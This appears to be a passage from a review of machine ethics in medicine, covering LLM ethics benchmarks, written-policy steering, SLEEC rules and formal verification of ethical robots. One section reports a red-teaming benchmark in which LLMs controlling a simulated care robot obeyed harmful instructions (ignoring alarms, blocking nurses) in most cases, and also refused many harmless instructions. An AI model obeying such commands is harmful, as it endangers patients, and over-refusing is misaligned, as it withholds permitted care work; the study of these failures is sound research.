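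A language model can hold a patient responsible for unhealthy behaviour without giving them lower priority for a kidney. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two patients who needed the same scarce treatment, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. People and models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly left the choice to chance. Reasoning at length before answering, if anything, made the models more likely to do so.

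This is not necessarily inconsistent, because someone can hold a patient responsible for drinking and still think he should not be denied a kidney for it. The models did describe allocating on that basis as unfair. But anyone who had asked them only about responsibility would have predicted the wrong allocation. In the kidney study described earlier, Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely flipped a coin, so how often models leave a choice to chance also seems to vary with the model and the question.

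*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama-3-8B on 60 very short yes-or-no cases. Each model answered every case three times, under a setting meant to minimise variation. Depending on the model, all three answers matched in 85% to 100% of cases. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time on average.

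Llama-3-8B, the weakest of the five models, never changed an answer across repeated runs. It approved the proposed action in only 17% of runs, while the others approved it in 39% to 44%. Perfect repeatability does not show good judgement, because a program that always rejected the action would be just as repeatable.

### Steering the choice with a written policy

A hospital that dislikes a model's priorities usually can't retrain it, but it can put a written policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConstBench*, tested how well this works. They ran ten open models, ranging from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters where the name gives a size, on 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 more general questions about medical ethics. Each model answered under three written policies and with no policy at all:

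- the American Medical Association's principles for physicians, which emphasise the patient's welfare
- guidance on AI for health from the World Health Organization (WHO), which emphasises autonomy and fair access
- a short safety prompt telling the model to do no harm first

The other nine models then graded each answer on 12 criteria, three for each principle, from 0 (not met) to 2 (fully met). Averaging the nine models' scores made them more reliable. The panel's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the ratings of three human annotators on 100 answers, compared with 0.59 for a single model's scores.

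On the clinical dilemmas, the WHO policy gave the best overall score for eight of the ten models. But it lowered Llama-3-8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25. The model's scores on all four principles fell, so the policy probably made its answers worse in general instead of improving them on one principle at the expense of another.

The safety prompt lowered the autonomy score on the clinical dilemmas for eight of the ten models. A designer who adds "first, do no harm" to make a system safer may therefore get one that gives less weight to what patients want.

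Yang and colleagues propose a selector that picks a policy for each model separately. The hospital names the principle it cares about most, P*. The selector discards any policy c that lowers the score for any principle P by more than 0.1 compared with no policy, and picks the best of the rest for P*:

choose the c with the highest Score(P*, c), provided that Score(P, c) ≥ Score(P, no policy) − 0.1 for every P

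These are Llama-3-8B's scores on the clinical dilemmas:

| Policy | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Justice | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 1.30 | Yes |
| Medical association | 1.68 | 1.73 | 1.91 | 1.37 | Yes |
| WHO | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.04 | No |
| Safety prompt | 1.32 | 1.64 | 1.70 | 1.13 | No |

If justice is the priority, the selector chooses the medical association's principles, which score 1.37, compared with 1.30 for "no policy". "No policy" always passes the test, so the selector can always return an option.

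The idea is sound, but the limit of 0.1 did not change any of the choices in these results. For all ten models and both sets of questions, the policy with the highest published score on any given principle also passes the test, so measuring each policy on the model and taking the best would have led to the same choices. The benefit comes from the measuring, which needs few dilemmas. With only 30, the selector agreed with the full test about 90% of the time and lost less than 0.02 points overall in the worst case.

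The limit also applies to average scores. If refusals by competent patients were a small part of the test, a policy could make a model much worse at handling them and barely change the autonomy score. A hospital that cares about a particular kind of case should set a separate limit for it.

A bigger problem is that the graders mostly marked what an answer discussed. The criteria include identifying possible harms, considering people's preferences, giving actionable advice and attending to vulnerable groups. An answer about the religious patient could do all of this, recommend arguing with him, and lose few marks. MedConstBench therefore shows that a written policy changes what models discuss, but not how often it changes the action they choose. The researchers could measure that by running the same policies on VALUEPRISM's cases.

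### Orders to a robotic attendant

A model's choice matters more when its output controls a machine. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models, released up to April 2026, by having each control a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model could use 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. It also received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore a sounding alarm, give one patient another's medication, or block a nurse's way to a patient. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles.

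On average, the models broke them in 54.4% of cases, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open ones. This matters for hospitals that can't send patient data to outside companies and so run open models locally. Newer and larger open models did better. Extra training on medical material made no significant difference overall.

The models refused instructions to steal or cause obvious destruction more reliably than instructions to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings. Those last two kinds of instruction can sound like ordinary clinical orders, and sometimes are. For example, one "harmful" instruction was to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine immediately. That could be a proper order from a nurse at the bedside but dangerous coming from a visitor, so the robot would need to identify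 the speaker.

Refusing can also be the wrong choice. When Nakao and Takemoto rewrote every instruction as a harmless one, the models still refused 11.9% of them on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third. They also added a reminder to behave responsibly for the 17 models that broke the principles most often. This lowered those models' average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, refused 96% of the harmless instructions, up from 7%.

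These results show that a model without a proper list of permitted actions can combine harmless skills into harmful acts. It can use moving and picking things up to block a nurse or empty a drug cart. MedEthEx's short menu of actions ruled out both. A designer who wants the same protection with a language model has to limit it to whole actions, such as "remind the patient" or "call the nurse", and have ordinary software reject anything else. The results don't show how a model weighs one duty against another, because the right response to nearly all the harmful instructions is to refuse.

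### Consistency where physicians disagree

Two patients who are alike in every relevant way should get the same advice, and a model that answers consistently gives it to them regardless of who is on duty. But if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten on a case that splits physicians 18 to 7, its answers don't show that the case is disputed.

Chandak and colleagues compare the models with the ideal of distributional pluralism, under which a model's answers should vary in the same proportions as a reference group's. Such answers would be informative as a description of medical opinion, but giving them to patients as recommendations would be hard to defend. If the group split 18 to 7, seven of every 25 identical patients would get the minority recommendation for no reason to do with them.

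The better objection to consistency is that a model that gives too little weight to autonomy does so for everyone who uses it. The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but a patient usually uses only the one that the hospital or company has chosen. By contrast, a patient who finds one doctor too pushy can ask for another, and colleagues may object to what that doctor recommends.

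The system's answers should vary between patients. The threshold rule is completely consistent, yet it gives the religious patient and the panicking patient different answers. In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) suggest giving a medical agent a profile of each patient's values, drawn from advance directives and questionnaires and updated as circumstances change. They have not tested the idea. It might not work well with a model that gives the patient's wishes little weight by default, and Chandak and colleagues cite evidence that models are hard to steer away from their default values.

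A machine should also recognise a disputed case and hand it over. The near-zero correlation shows that asking the model repeatedly won't identify such cases. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't look promising either. In the study by Mitsuyama and colleagues, the models' median confidence in their own answers ranged from 0.75 to 0.95, although any two of them disagreed about one case in five. DeepSeek-R1 had a median confidence of 0.85 and changed its answer at least once in 15% of the cases.

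The signal therefore has to come from outside the model. A hospital could put the same case to several models and pass it to a clinician if their answers differ, though nobody has shown that models' answers differ on the cases where physicians disagree. It could also survey its clinicians on common kinds of dilemma and flag the kinds they disagree on. Bisson and colleagues would require a person to step in whenever the risk is high or the outcome irreversible. This rule is crude and would send many easy cases to clinicians, but it doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

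### Stated reasons and actual reasons

The models' explanations in VALUEPRISM mentioned an average of 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally, though they apparently gave more space to the side the model chose. The study did not test whether the principles in an explanation had produced the choice. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether models represent these principles internally in a way that affects their decisions.

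If a model gives the same answer every time, we can't tell from this whether it weighs both sides or only discusses them for show, because a careful clinician who weighs both sides would also reach the same answer every time.

Mitsuyama and colleagues asked models for the answer first and the reason last. A model writes its text in order, so the written reason came too late to influence the answer, unless the model had reasoned before starting its reply, as some of these models do. Asking for the reason first at least allows it to influence the answer.

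A more direct test is to change the fact that the model cites and see whether its choice changes. Suppose it recommends accepting the religious patient's refusal because the decision is fully autonomous. The tester rewrites the case so that the patient is refusing out of panic, keeps the infection and the drug the same, and asks again. If the model still recommends accepting the refusal, full autonomy probably did not decide the first answer. The reversals in VALUEPRISM come close to this test, but the researchers did not match them to the reasons each model had given. The Andersons' cases would suit the test because some pairs differ on only one duty.

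How much this matters depends on the model's role. A clinician who gets advice can judge the argument on its merits, and a good argument is useful even if it didn't determine the model's advice. A reviewer who wants to know why a model acted, and whether it will do the same again, needs the actual reason. Bisson and colleagues propose that every medical agent consult an ethical reasoning module, which would record the trade-offs that the agent and the module discussed. The record would show what the two programs wrote to each other, but a reviewer could still doubt whether any of it determined the action.

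A builder can avoid part of the problem by using the model only to score the case. The model reads the conversation and answers the questions that MedEthEx's users answered, such as whether the patient understands the consequences and how much harm the treatment would prevent. The threshold rule then determines the action from those scores. The model may still misread the patient or give an unreliable explanation of a score, but the written rule shows why those scores led to that action.

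## Proving that a machine follows its rule

A good written rule doesn't help if the machine doesn't follow it. A program can break its rule because of a coding mistake or because events happen in an order nobody foresaw. Builders can test a machine on sample cases, but passing those tests doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rule in other cases.

In formal verification, the builder writes a specification, an exact statement of what the system must do, and then uses logic to prove that a model of the system meets it in every situation the model covers. For the threshold rule, a program can check all 18 possible refusals. A care robot is harder to check, because falls, alarms and refusals can come in any order and at any time.

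### Hospital robots that need a proof

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should act only when it has a proof that the action is permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen. They set two requirements:

1. Robots take only permissible actions.
2. Robots perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts between the available actions.

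The builders write the ethical code in a logic that can express what a robot ought to do and what it does. They add general facts about time and events, and particular facts such as the hospital's floor plan. A program called a theorem prover then tries to determine whether the action is permissible by searching for a chain of valid steps from these statements to a conclusion. If the program can't determine this, the robot stops and consults people.

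Bringsjord and colleagues give an example with two robots in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient whom staff expect to recover, and could switch off the patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people. The other looks after a patient in extreme pain and could delay a very expensive painkiller to save money. The best outcome is that neither robot takes these actions. The researchers asked whether a theorem prover could derive that outcome from each of four ethical codes.

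| Code | First robot ought to | Second robot ought to | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Switch off life support | (Not covered) | No |
| J* | Switch off life support | Delay the painkiller | No |
| O | (Not covered) | Give the painkiller on time | No |
| O* | Keep life support on | Give the painkiller on time | Yes |

The proof for O* is short. O* includes O, so the second robot ought not to delay the painkiller. O* adds the rule that the first robot ought not to switch off life support. If both robots do what they ought to do, the best outcome follows.

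J and J* fail because they require the first robot to end its patient's life. O fails only because it does not cover the first robot, so the best outcome is possible but not guaranteed. The main attraction of demanding a proof is that it rules out codes with gaps as well as harmful ones.

However, the proof assumes that the robots meet their obligations. It therefore helps people choose a code, but does not show that any robot's software follows it. The robots were also imaginary, although Bringsjord and colleagues did run the reasoning on a computer. They gave no running times, but estimated that a real setting would need no more than about four million formulas for its facts and rules, which they thought provers could already handle fast enough. They also acknowledged that their method did not yet cover what a robot should do after someone has failed in a duty, the problem that Chisholm's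 puzzle raises.

### Rules with exceptions

Few clinicians can read deontic logic, so most can't easily tell whether a formal code matches what they meant. In 2022 Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a method for turning broad principles into rules of the form "when X, then Y, unless Z". They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns the rules cover.

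*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) quotes a rule for a healthcare robot. The robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. A later addition makes the robot open the curtains even then if the user is highly distressed.

The word "unless" is surprisingly hard to define formally. Some early formal versions treated it as an inclusive "or", which *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* rejects because it leads to logical inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. Even with a better definition, researchers can disagree about which exception takes priority.

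De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes to exercise and eat well in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, when a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule has three exceptions:

- If the patient has done fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
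- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are and what they would like to do.
- If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The team intends the robot to reach the third exception only after it has tried encouragement, so that it doesn't mistake a lack of motivation for an injury. They would leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. But *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the language in which the last exception whose condition holds apparently takes effect whether or not the earlier ones hold. Under that reading, a patient who hurts a knee gets a nurse at once, whereas under the team's reading the robot may first urge the patient to continue. A hospital should choose between the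 two readings before anyone checks the rules, because a checker will accept either.

### A fall and a fire

Calinescu and colleagues work through two rules for ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

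Each rule is sensible on its own, and the exception in the second protects the person's autonomy. Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. The first rule requires a call by minute 3, but the second forbids any call until after minute 4, so the robot has to break one of them.

A satisfiability solver can find this conflict automatically. It is a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true together, or proves that there are none. Let s be the minute when the alarm sounds and c the minute when the robot calls. After a refusal at minute 0, the two rules become:

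s ≤ c ≤ s + 2 and c > 4

If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can satisfy both rules by calling at minute 4.5. If it sounds at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3 and also after minute 4, which is impossible. The same happens for any alarm in the first two minutes after the refusal. Nobody has to suggest the time of the alarm, because the solver searches for a sequence of events in which the robot has broken no rule so far but can't continue without breaking one.

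Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This solves the problem when the fall comes first, because the robot can always call between the end of the ban and the alarm's deadline. It can still fail when the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, and the person falls and refuses help at minute 1.5, before the robot has called. The ban lasts until minute 2.5, but the deadline is minute 2.

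It would be better to lift the ban whenever the smoke alarm is sounding. Someone who refuses help after a fall has not refused the fire brigade, and there is no ethical reason to wait even a minute. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority when they describe how the robot would enforce its rules, but the written rules don't include that priority.

The solver also finds a worse fault in the second rule. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule stops the robot from calling for help when a person needs it most. Applying the ban only if the person is responsive fixes this, but the robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether anyone answers.

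### Five questions for a solver

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) turns five kinds of fault, including conflicts, into questions that a solver can answer. In the table, a history is a sequence of events with their times and the robot's measurements.

| Fault | The rules have it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | No history triggers the rule and obeys all the rules | Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and do not open them within 40 |
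| Conflict in some situations | A history has broken no rule yet, but every continuation breaks one | The fall and the smoke alarm |
| Redundancy | No history breaks this rule while obeying the others | A 30-minute limit for opening the curtains, when other rules already ensure 20 |
| Too restrictive | No history includes a wanted behaviour and obeys all the rules | Call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, when the robot should stay for 30 |
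| Insufficient | Some history includes an unwanted behaviour and obeys all the rules | A rule to open the curtains for a dressed user, with nothing to forbid opening them for an undressed one |

For the last two checks, people must list what the robot should be able to do and what it must never do. The check for conflicts needs only the rules. It is worth running before the rules go into a robot, because in standard deontic logic a single conflict can make every action obligatory.

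### What the checkers have found

In the evaluation by Feng and colleagues, eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, drones that look for tree disease, and factory robots. The checker found 62 faults. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes the improved version of the tool and reports 40 faults for what seem to be the same 233 rules. That is roughly one fault for every four to six rules, which is a lot for rules that experts wrote with care. Some of these faults are harmless, such as redundant rules, which only waste a reviewer's time.

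The people who wrote the rules also have to understand what the checker reports. The first version of its report listed every measurement at every moment, most of them irrelevant. Kolyakov and colleagues shortened the list and tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor, each of whom used the old version on some systems and the new one on others. All four worked faster with the new version, taking on average about 43% less time to resolve a conflict and 52% less to deal with an insufficient set of rules. Four people are too few for a reliable figure, and part of the gain came from a feature that completes rules as the user types.

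Another checker, SLEECVAL, has the same readability problem, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to explain SLEECVAL's results. This use seems fairly safe. A wrong explanation may mislead the reader, but the conflict that the checker found is still real.

Some conflicts appear only when circumstances change in the middle of a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies the LEGOS-SLEEC checker to a system that monitors a patient's vital signs. While the system is tracking the patient outdoors, the patient changes their consent so that it no longer allows tracking. Stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring, so the controller gets stuck. Designers who considered only the start of each task would miss this conflict between autonomy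 and beneficence.

Software can also apply SLEEC rules while the robot is running. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates them into classical logic, so that a program can work out the robot's obligations from what it observes. De Sanctis and colleagues put an enforcer around their rehabilitation robot to monitor it and steer it back within the rules. They tested the enforcer in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it added negligible running time.

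### Model checking an agent's choices

Good rules don't help if the robot's design breaks them. A model checker automatically searches all the states that a model of the design can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that led to it. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which ALMI finishes its current task before dealing with an emergency. In the sequence the checker returned, the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the errand and two more before it calls for help, which breaks the four-minute limit.

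Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues apply model checking to the program that makes the ethical choice. They write the program as explicit beliefs, goals and rules, in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) style. A belief might be "the patient has refused the tablet". The checker gives the program every possible combination of the relevant beliefs and examines what it does with each, so no realistic model of the ward is needed. The proof covers what the program does given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true.

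Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved that a program follows its rule for choosing between plans according to ranked ethical concerns. Dennis explains in *Verifiable Machine Ethics* how the program compares two plans. It ignores the concerns that both plans violate, then compares the most serious remaining concern that each violates. The plan that violates the more serious concern is worse. If the two concerns are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse.

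In one example, an unmanned aircraft on the ground chooses to turn left, which damages the aircraft and airport equipment. Turning right would also risk hitting people, and continuing would risk hitting a manned aircraft.

The method works for the four refusals if the concerns are narrow enough. Suppose they are, from most to least serious:

1. contesting a fully autonomous refusal
2. leaving the patient to a preventable harm or a large loss of benefit
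3. contesting any refusal

For the antibiotic, accepting the refusal violates only the second concern, while trying again violates the first and third, so the program accepts. For the minor remedy, accepting violates no concern, so the program accepts there too. For the chemotherapy and the facial surgery, accepting violates the second concern and trying again violates only the third, so the program tries again. All four answers are right because these concerns restate the threshold rule.

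Dennis and colleagues proved that their program always chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. In one check, they replaced the real plans with unnamed ones and tried every combination of violated concerns. In another, they fixed the set of plans, varied which were available, and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a road only if it had no field to land in. Checking the refusal version would take very little computation, because with three concerns each action can violate any of eight combinations, which gives 64 cases for two actions.

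### A property in temporal logic

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) verified a component that predicts the consequences of a robot's possible actions. The component simulates each available action and scores how bad the outcome would be for the people and for the robot. It keeps only the actions that are best for the people and, among those, the ones that are best for the robot. The robot's ordinary software then chooses from the remaining actions.

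To check this component alone, they gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. Each action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a person falls into a hole, the robot falls into the hole, a person is in a collision, or the robot is. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. One of the properties they proved is that if the component selects an action that it predicts will leave a person in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action. In temporal logic, which describes what holds over time, this is:

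□( B(selected(a₁)) ∧ B(hole(a₁)) → B(hole(a₂)) ∧ B(hole(a₃)) ∧ B(hole(a₄)) )

Here □ means "it is always the case that", B means "the component believes that", and hole(a) means that action a leaves a person in the hole. A similar property for a reminder robot would be that it never selects an action it expects to cause serious harm unless it expects every other action to cause serious harm too.

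They also checked the component inside a complete, very simple world consisting of a grid of 25 squares with a robot, two people and a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its destination, but could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and the second person. That person fell in with a probability of about 72%. The component could only choose the best of the moves it was given, and sometimes none of them would save the second person.

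The 2015 paper has no state counts or running times, but Dennis and colleagues mention that the whole prototype took less than a week to build.

### The cost of a third option

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, does give these figures for a controller that ran on a real robot. The robot was a Nao, like the Andersons' care robot, and a second Nao stood in for a person who might walk towards danger. About once a second, the controller simulated each task the robot might do next, and its decision module selected one. If every task would let the person come too close to danger, a planner added three more tasks, each sending the robot to a point where it could intercept the person.

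The decision module followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which the team chose because they are simple and well known, not because they are good ethics. It compared tasks first by the person's safety, then by obedience to the person's orders, and then by the robot's safety. Tasks that were safe enough counted as equally safe, so the module compared them by the next law.

The team verified a property for each of the three laws on an ordinary desktop computer. One is that if the robot passes up a task that would take it closer to the place a person ordered it to go, that task would put the person in more danger than the one it chose.

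| Tasks to choose from | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, with no assumptions | Not known | Stopped after a week |
| Three, with added assumptions | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Adding one task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even assuming that comparisons between tasks are transitive and asymmetric.

The team also needed these assumptions to prove that the module always eventually selects a task. When they tried the proof without them, the checker quickly found a counterexample in which the comparisons form a cycle, as majority votes among duties can, and the robot selects nothing. With the assumptions, the proof succeeded after about three days. Bremner and colleagues argue informally that their comparisons satisfy the assumptions. That is plausible because "safe enough" has a fixed cut-off, so if one task ties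 with a second and the second ties with a third, the first also ties with the third.

They consider three tasks sufficient for the proof because the planner generates three. But in the rescue experiments, the module chose from five tasks, the planner's three plus the robot's two original destinations. The proof doesn't cover this case, although this probably makes little difference because the module compares only two tasks at a time.

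The controller does improve on the 2015 work in one important way. Dennis and colleagues had to rewrite the original robot's software before they could check it, so their proof applied to the rewritten version. Bremner and colleagues wrote the decision module in a restricted form of Python, an ordinary programming language, and used a program to translate it into the checker's model. This makes the model less likely to differ from the robot's software, and builders can reuse the translator for other rules.

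### Keeping the verified part small

In this design, a large system perceives the world, makes plans and moves the robot, while a small component filters or ranks the large system's proposed actions. Most of the robot's software therefore needs no proof. Researchers call the small component an ethical layer, a governor, an enforcer or a guardrail. Dennis contrasts this design with systems that treat every decision as an ethical one, where no such component can be separated out.

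A medical machine has the same design if a language model only scores the case and the threshold rule picks the action. The builder can completely verify the component that applies the rule without understanding how the language model works. They also have to show that every action must pass through that component before it reaches the patient, which is mostly ordinary software engineering. If the language model can message the pharmacy directly, for example, verifying the component doesn't prove that the machine follows its rule.

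The component has to stay small because each extra yes-or-no belief can double the number of combinations to check. Writing the rule as conditions instead of weights also helps. An earlier version of the robot controller combined its measurements into a single score. Bremner and colleagues abandoned that score partly because arbitrary numbers can make the search enormous or even infinite.

Besides proving that the component follows its rule, builders should add some simple checks, as Dennis recommends, for example that safety concerns override others and that the system obeys the law. Her example is a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Its designers gave small negative scores to turning on the lights and to people leaving the house. In a fire at night, both are means of getting people to safety, so the system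 would not evacuate them. It followed its rule exactly, but a check that it always tries to evacuate people in a fire would have exposed the problem.

A component that can only reject actions is also no help when every proposed action is bad. Bremner and colleagues added the planner for this reason. A simpler solution for a medical machine is to include "call a clinician" in every set of proposed actions, so that the component always has an acceptable one to select.

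## What a proof leaves open

A proof that a machine follows its rule is only as useful as the rule and the scores that go into it. Nobody can yet prove much about some machines, including those that run on language models.

### Deciding what to prove

When people disagree about a dilemma, designers have no agreed answer against which to prove the machine correct. A common response is to ask the stakeholders, the people the machine will affect, for their values and priorities. The designers write these into the machine in a readable form, and the stakeholders approve them. On this view, the machine is then correct by construction and needs no further checking.

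Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, reject this view because of a mistake in their own work, where the smart home would not evacuate people from a fire at night. In a simplified version of its model, having the lights on scores −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe scores +10. At night people need the lights on to get out, so the doctrine of double effect forbids this small bad effect as a means to safety.

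Stakeholders could easily have approved every line of this model, because electricity costs something, safety matters far more, and many people accept the doctrine. The fault appears only when a program combines these statements. Even the developers could not agree at first on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards scoring the electricity as a separate result of having the lights on, which would make it a side effect rather than a means.

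That change might not be enough, because the doctrine also requires at least one intended result to be good. The simplified model lists two intended results, the lights being on and people leaving the house, and gives neither a positive score. The designers would probably also have to list people's safety as an intended result, and few stakeholders would notice that it was missing.

Dennis and Fisher propose proving two kinds of property. The first kind shows that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, usually by showing that it always picks the least bad action by that theory. The second kind shows that the designers chose the right rules, by checking scenarios where people already know what the machine should do, such as a fire in the smart home. This division resembles the usual one between verification, which checks whether a system was built correctly, and validation, which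 checks whether it was the right system to build.

This is a good answer to much of the disagreement, because people who disagree about a dilemma can still agree about many scenarios. Clinicians who disagree about whether to argue with the cancer patient or leave him alone can presumably agree that a robot must call for help if a patient is unconscious. They can also agree that strengthening the case for an action should never make a rule stop choosing it, and the threshold rule meets this condition in all 18 possible cases.

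However, checking scenarios reveals faults only in scenarios that someone has thought of. The answers can also change if a machine learns its users' preferences. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a machine could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag any preference that conflicts with them. For instance, a reminder robot might learn that a patient hates being disturbed. Rechecking could then show, before the patient needed help, that the robot would no longer call for it.

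### When the scores are wrong

A proof takes the scores as given, so a wrong score can still lead to wrong advice. Under MedEthEx's clauses, changing the description of a refusal from "fully autonomous" to "not fully autonomous" reverses the advice in seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit. The advice stays the same only when the treatment would prevent no harm and bring little or no benefit.

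The nearest evidence on how reliably clinicians make this judgement concerns decisional capacity. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, studied 195 consecutive patients on a medical ward in a university hospital. Of these, 38 were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment and clearly could not consent. A senior psychiatrist judged that another 14 lacked capacity. Experienced clinicians recognised eight of those 14 (57.1%) and were right about 96.5% of the patients who had capacity. A specialised questionnaire did worse on both counts, identifying five of the 14.

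These percentages imply that the clinicians judged 13 patients to lack capacity, five of them wrongly, and missed six others who did lack it. If the clinicians had supplied the scores, a fully verified machine could have accepted a refusal of life-saving treatment from any of those six. The five wrongly judged to lack capacity would have had an unwelcome second conversation. The psychiatrist may also have been wrong about some patients. Because the psychiatrist found only 14 patients who lacked capacity, the share of such patients that clinicians recognise could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 82%.

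Clinicians may be even less reliable at judging full autonomy, which also requires freedom from pressure, irrational fear and passing moods. Borderline patients are common too. *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* reports some incapacity in 28 of 114 older patients with blood cancer, who were assessed by structured interview. Half of the 28 were only one level below full competence on a five-level scale. A yes-or-no rule must classify each of them as either competent or not.

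A robot must also turn continuous sensor readings into statements that are true or false. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) points out that there are many ways to do this, and that a machine can use only a narrow interpretation of a general term. For example, someone has to decide how many seconds of silence make a patient "unresponsive".

Dennis and Fisher (2018) propose using a separate component to assess each ethically relevant feature, such as safety or privacy. Each component reports to an arbiter that applies the rule. Different features need different methods, because a simulation can predict a collision but not a threat to someone's autonomy. Separating the components lets builders measure how accurate each assessment is.

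This makes it easier to find out where accurate assessments matter most, though it does not make the assessments more accurate. A program can go through the arbiter's possible inputs and list every case in which one wrong score would change the advice. A hospital could then require a second opinion on autonomy in the seven combinations where a wrong autonomy score would change the advice, and skip it in cases like the minor remedy. *Project DECIDE II*, a trial of support for people with dementia, includes a plan for measuring accuracy that a hospital could copy. If the patient agrees, care managers record the conversations in which they assess capacity, and a physician or psychotherapist judges capacity again from the recording.

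### The cost of judging whole plans

Choosing one action from a short list takes a computer very little work. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) shows that the work grows only in proportion to the number of actions times the number of values. The eldercare robot needs to look up only 42 scores.

Plans are much harder to check because the number of possible plans grows quickly. If the robot uses each of its six actions at most once, it can combine them in 63 ways, or in 1,956 ways if the order matters. If it can repeat actions, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible ten-step plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need about a minute to check them all, and about 116 years to check every 20-step plan.

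Judging each step separately avoids this cost but can give the wrong answer. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, point out that a utilitarian machine would then have to reject any action that temporarily made things worse, even if a much larger benefit depended on it. A painful injection is an obvious medical example. They worked out how hard it is to judge a finished plan under several principles:

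| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not have avoided any of the final harm | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | None of the final harm is a means to its goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It meets the conditions for deontology and for no harm as a means, its goals include something good and nothing bad, and its result is good overall | co-NP-complete |
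| Asimov's first law | No other plan would have avoided any of the final harm | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No other plan leads to a better result | PSPACE-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For deontology, the number of steps grows only in proportion to the length of the plan.

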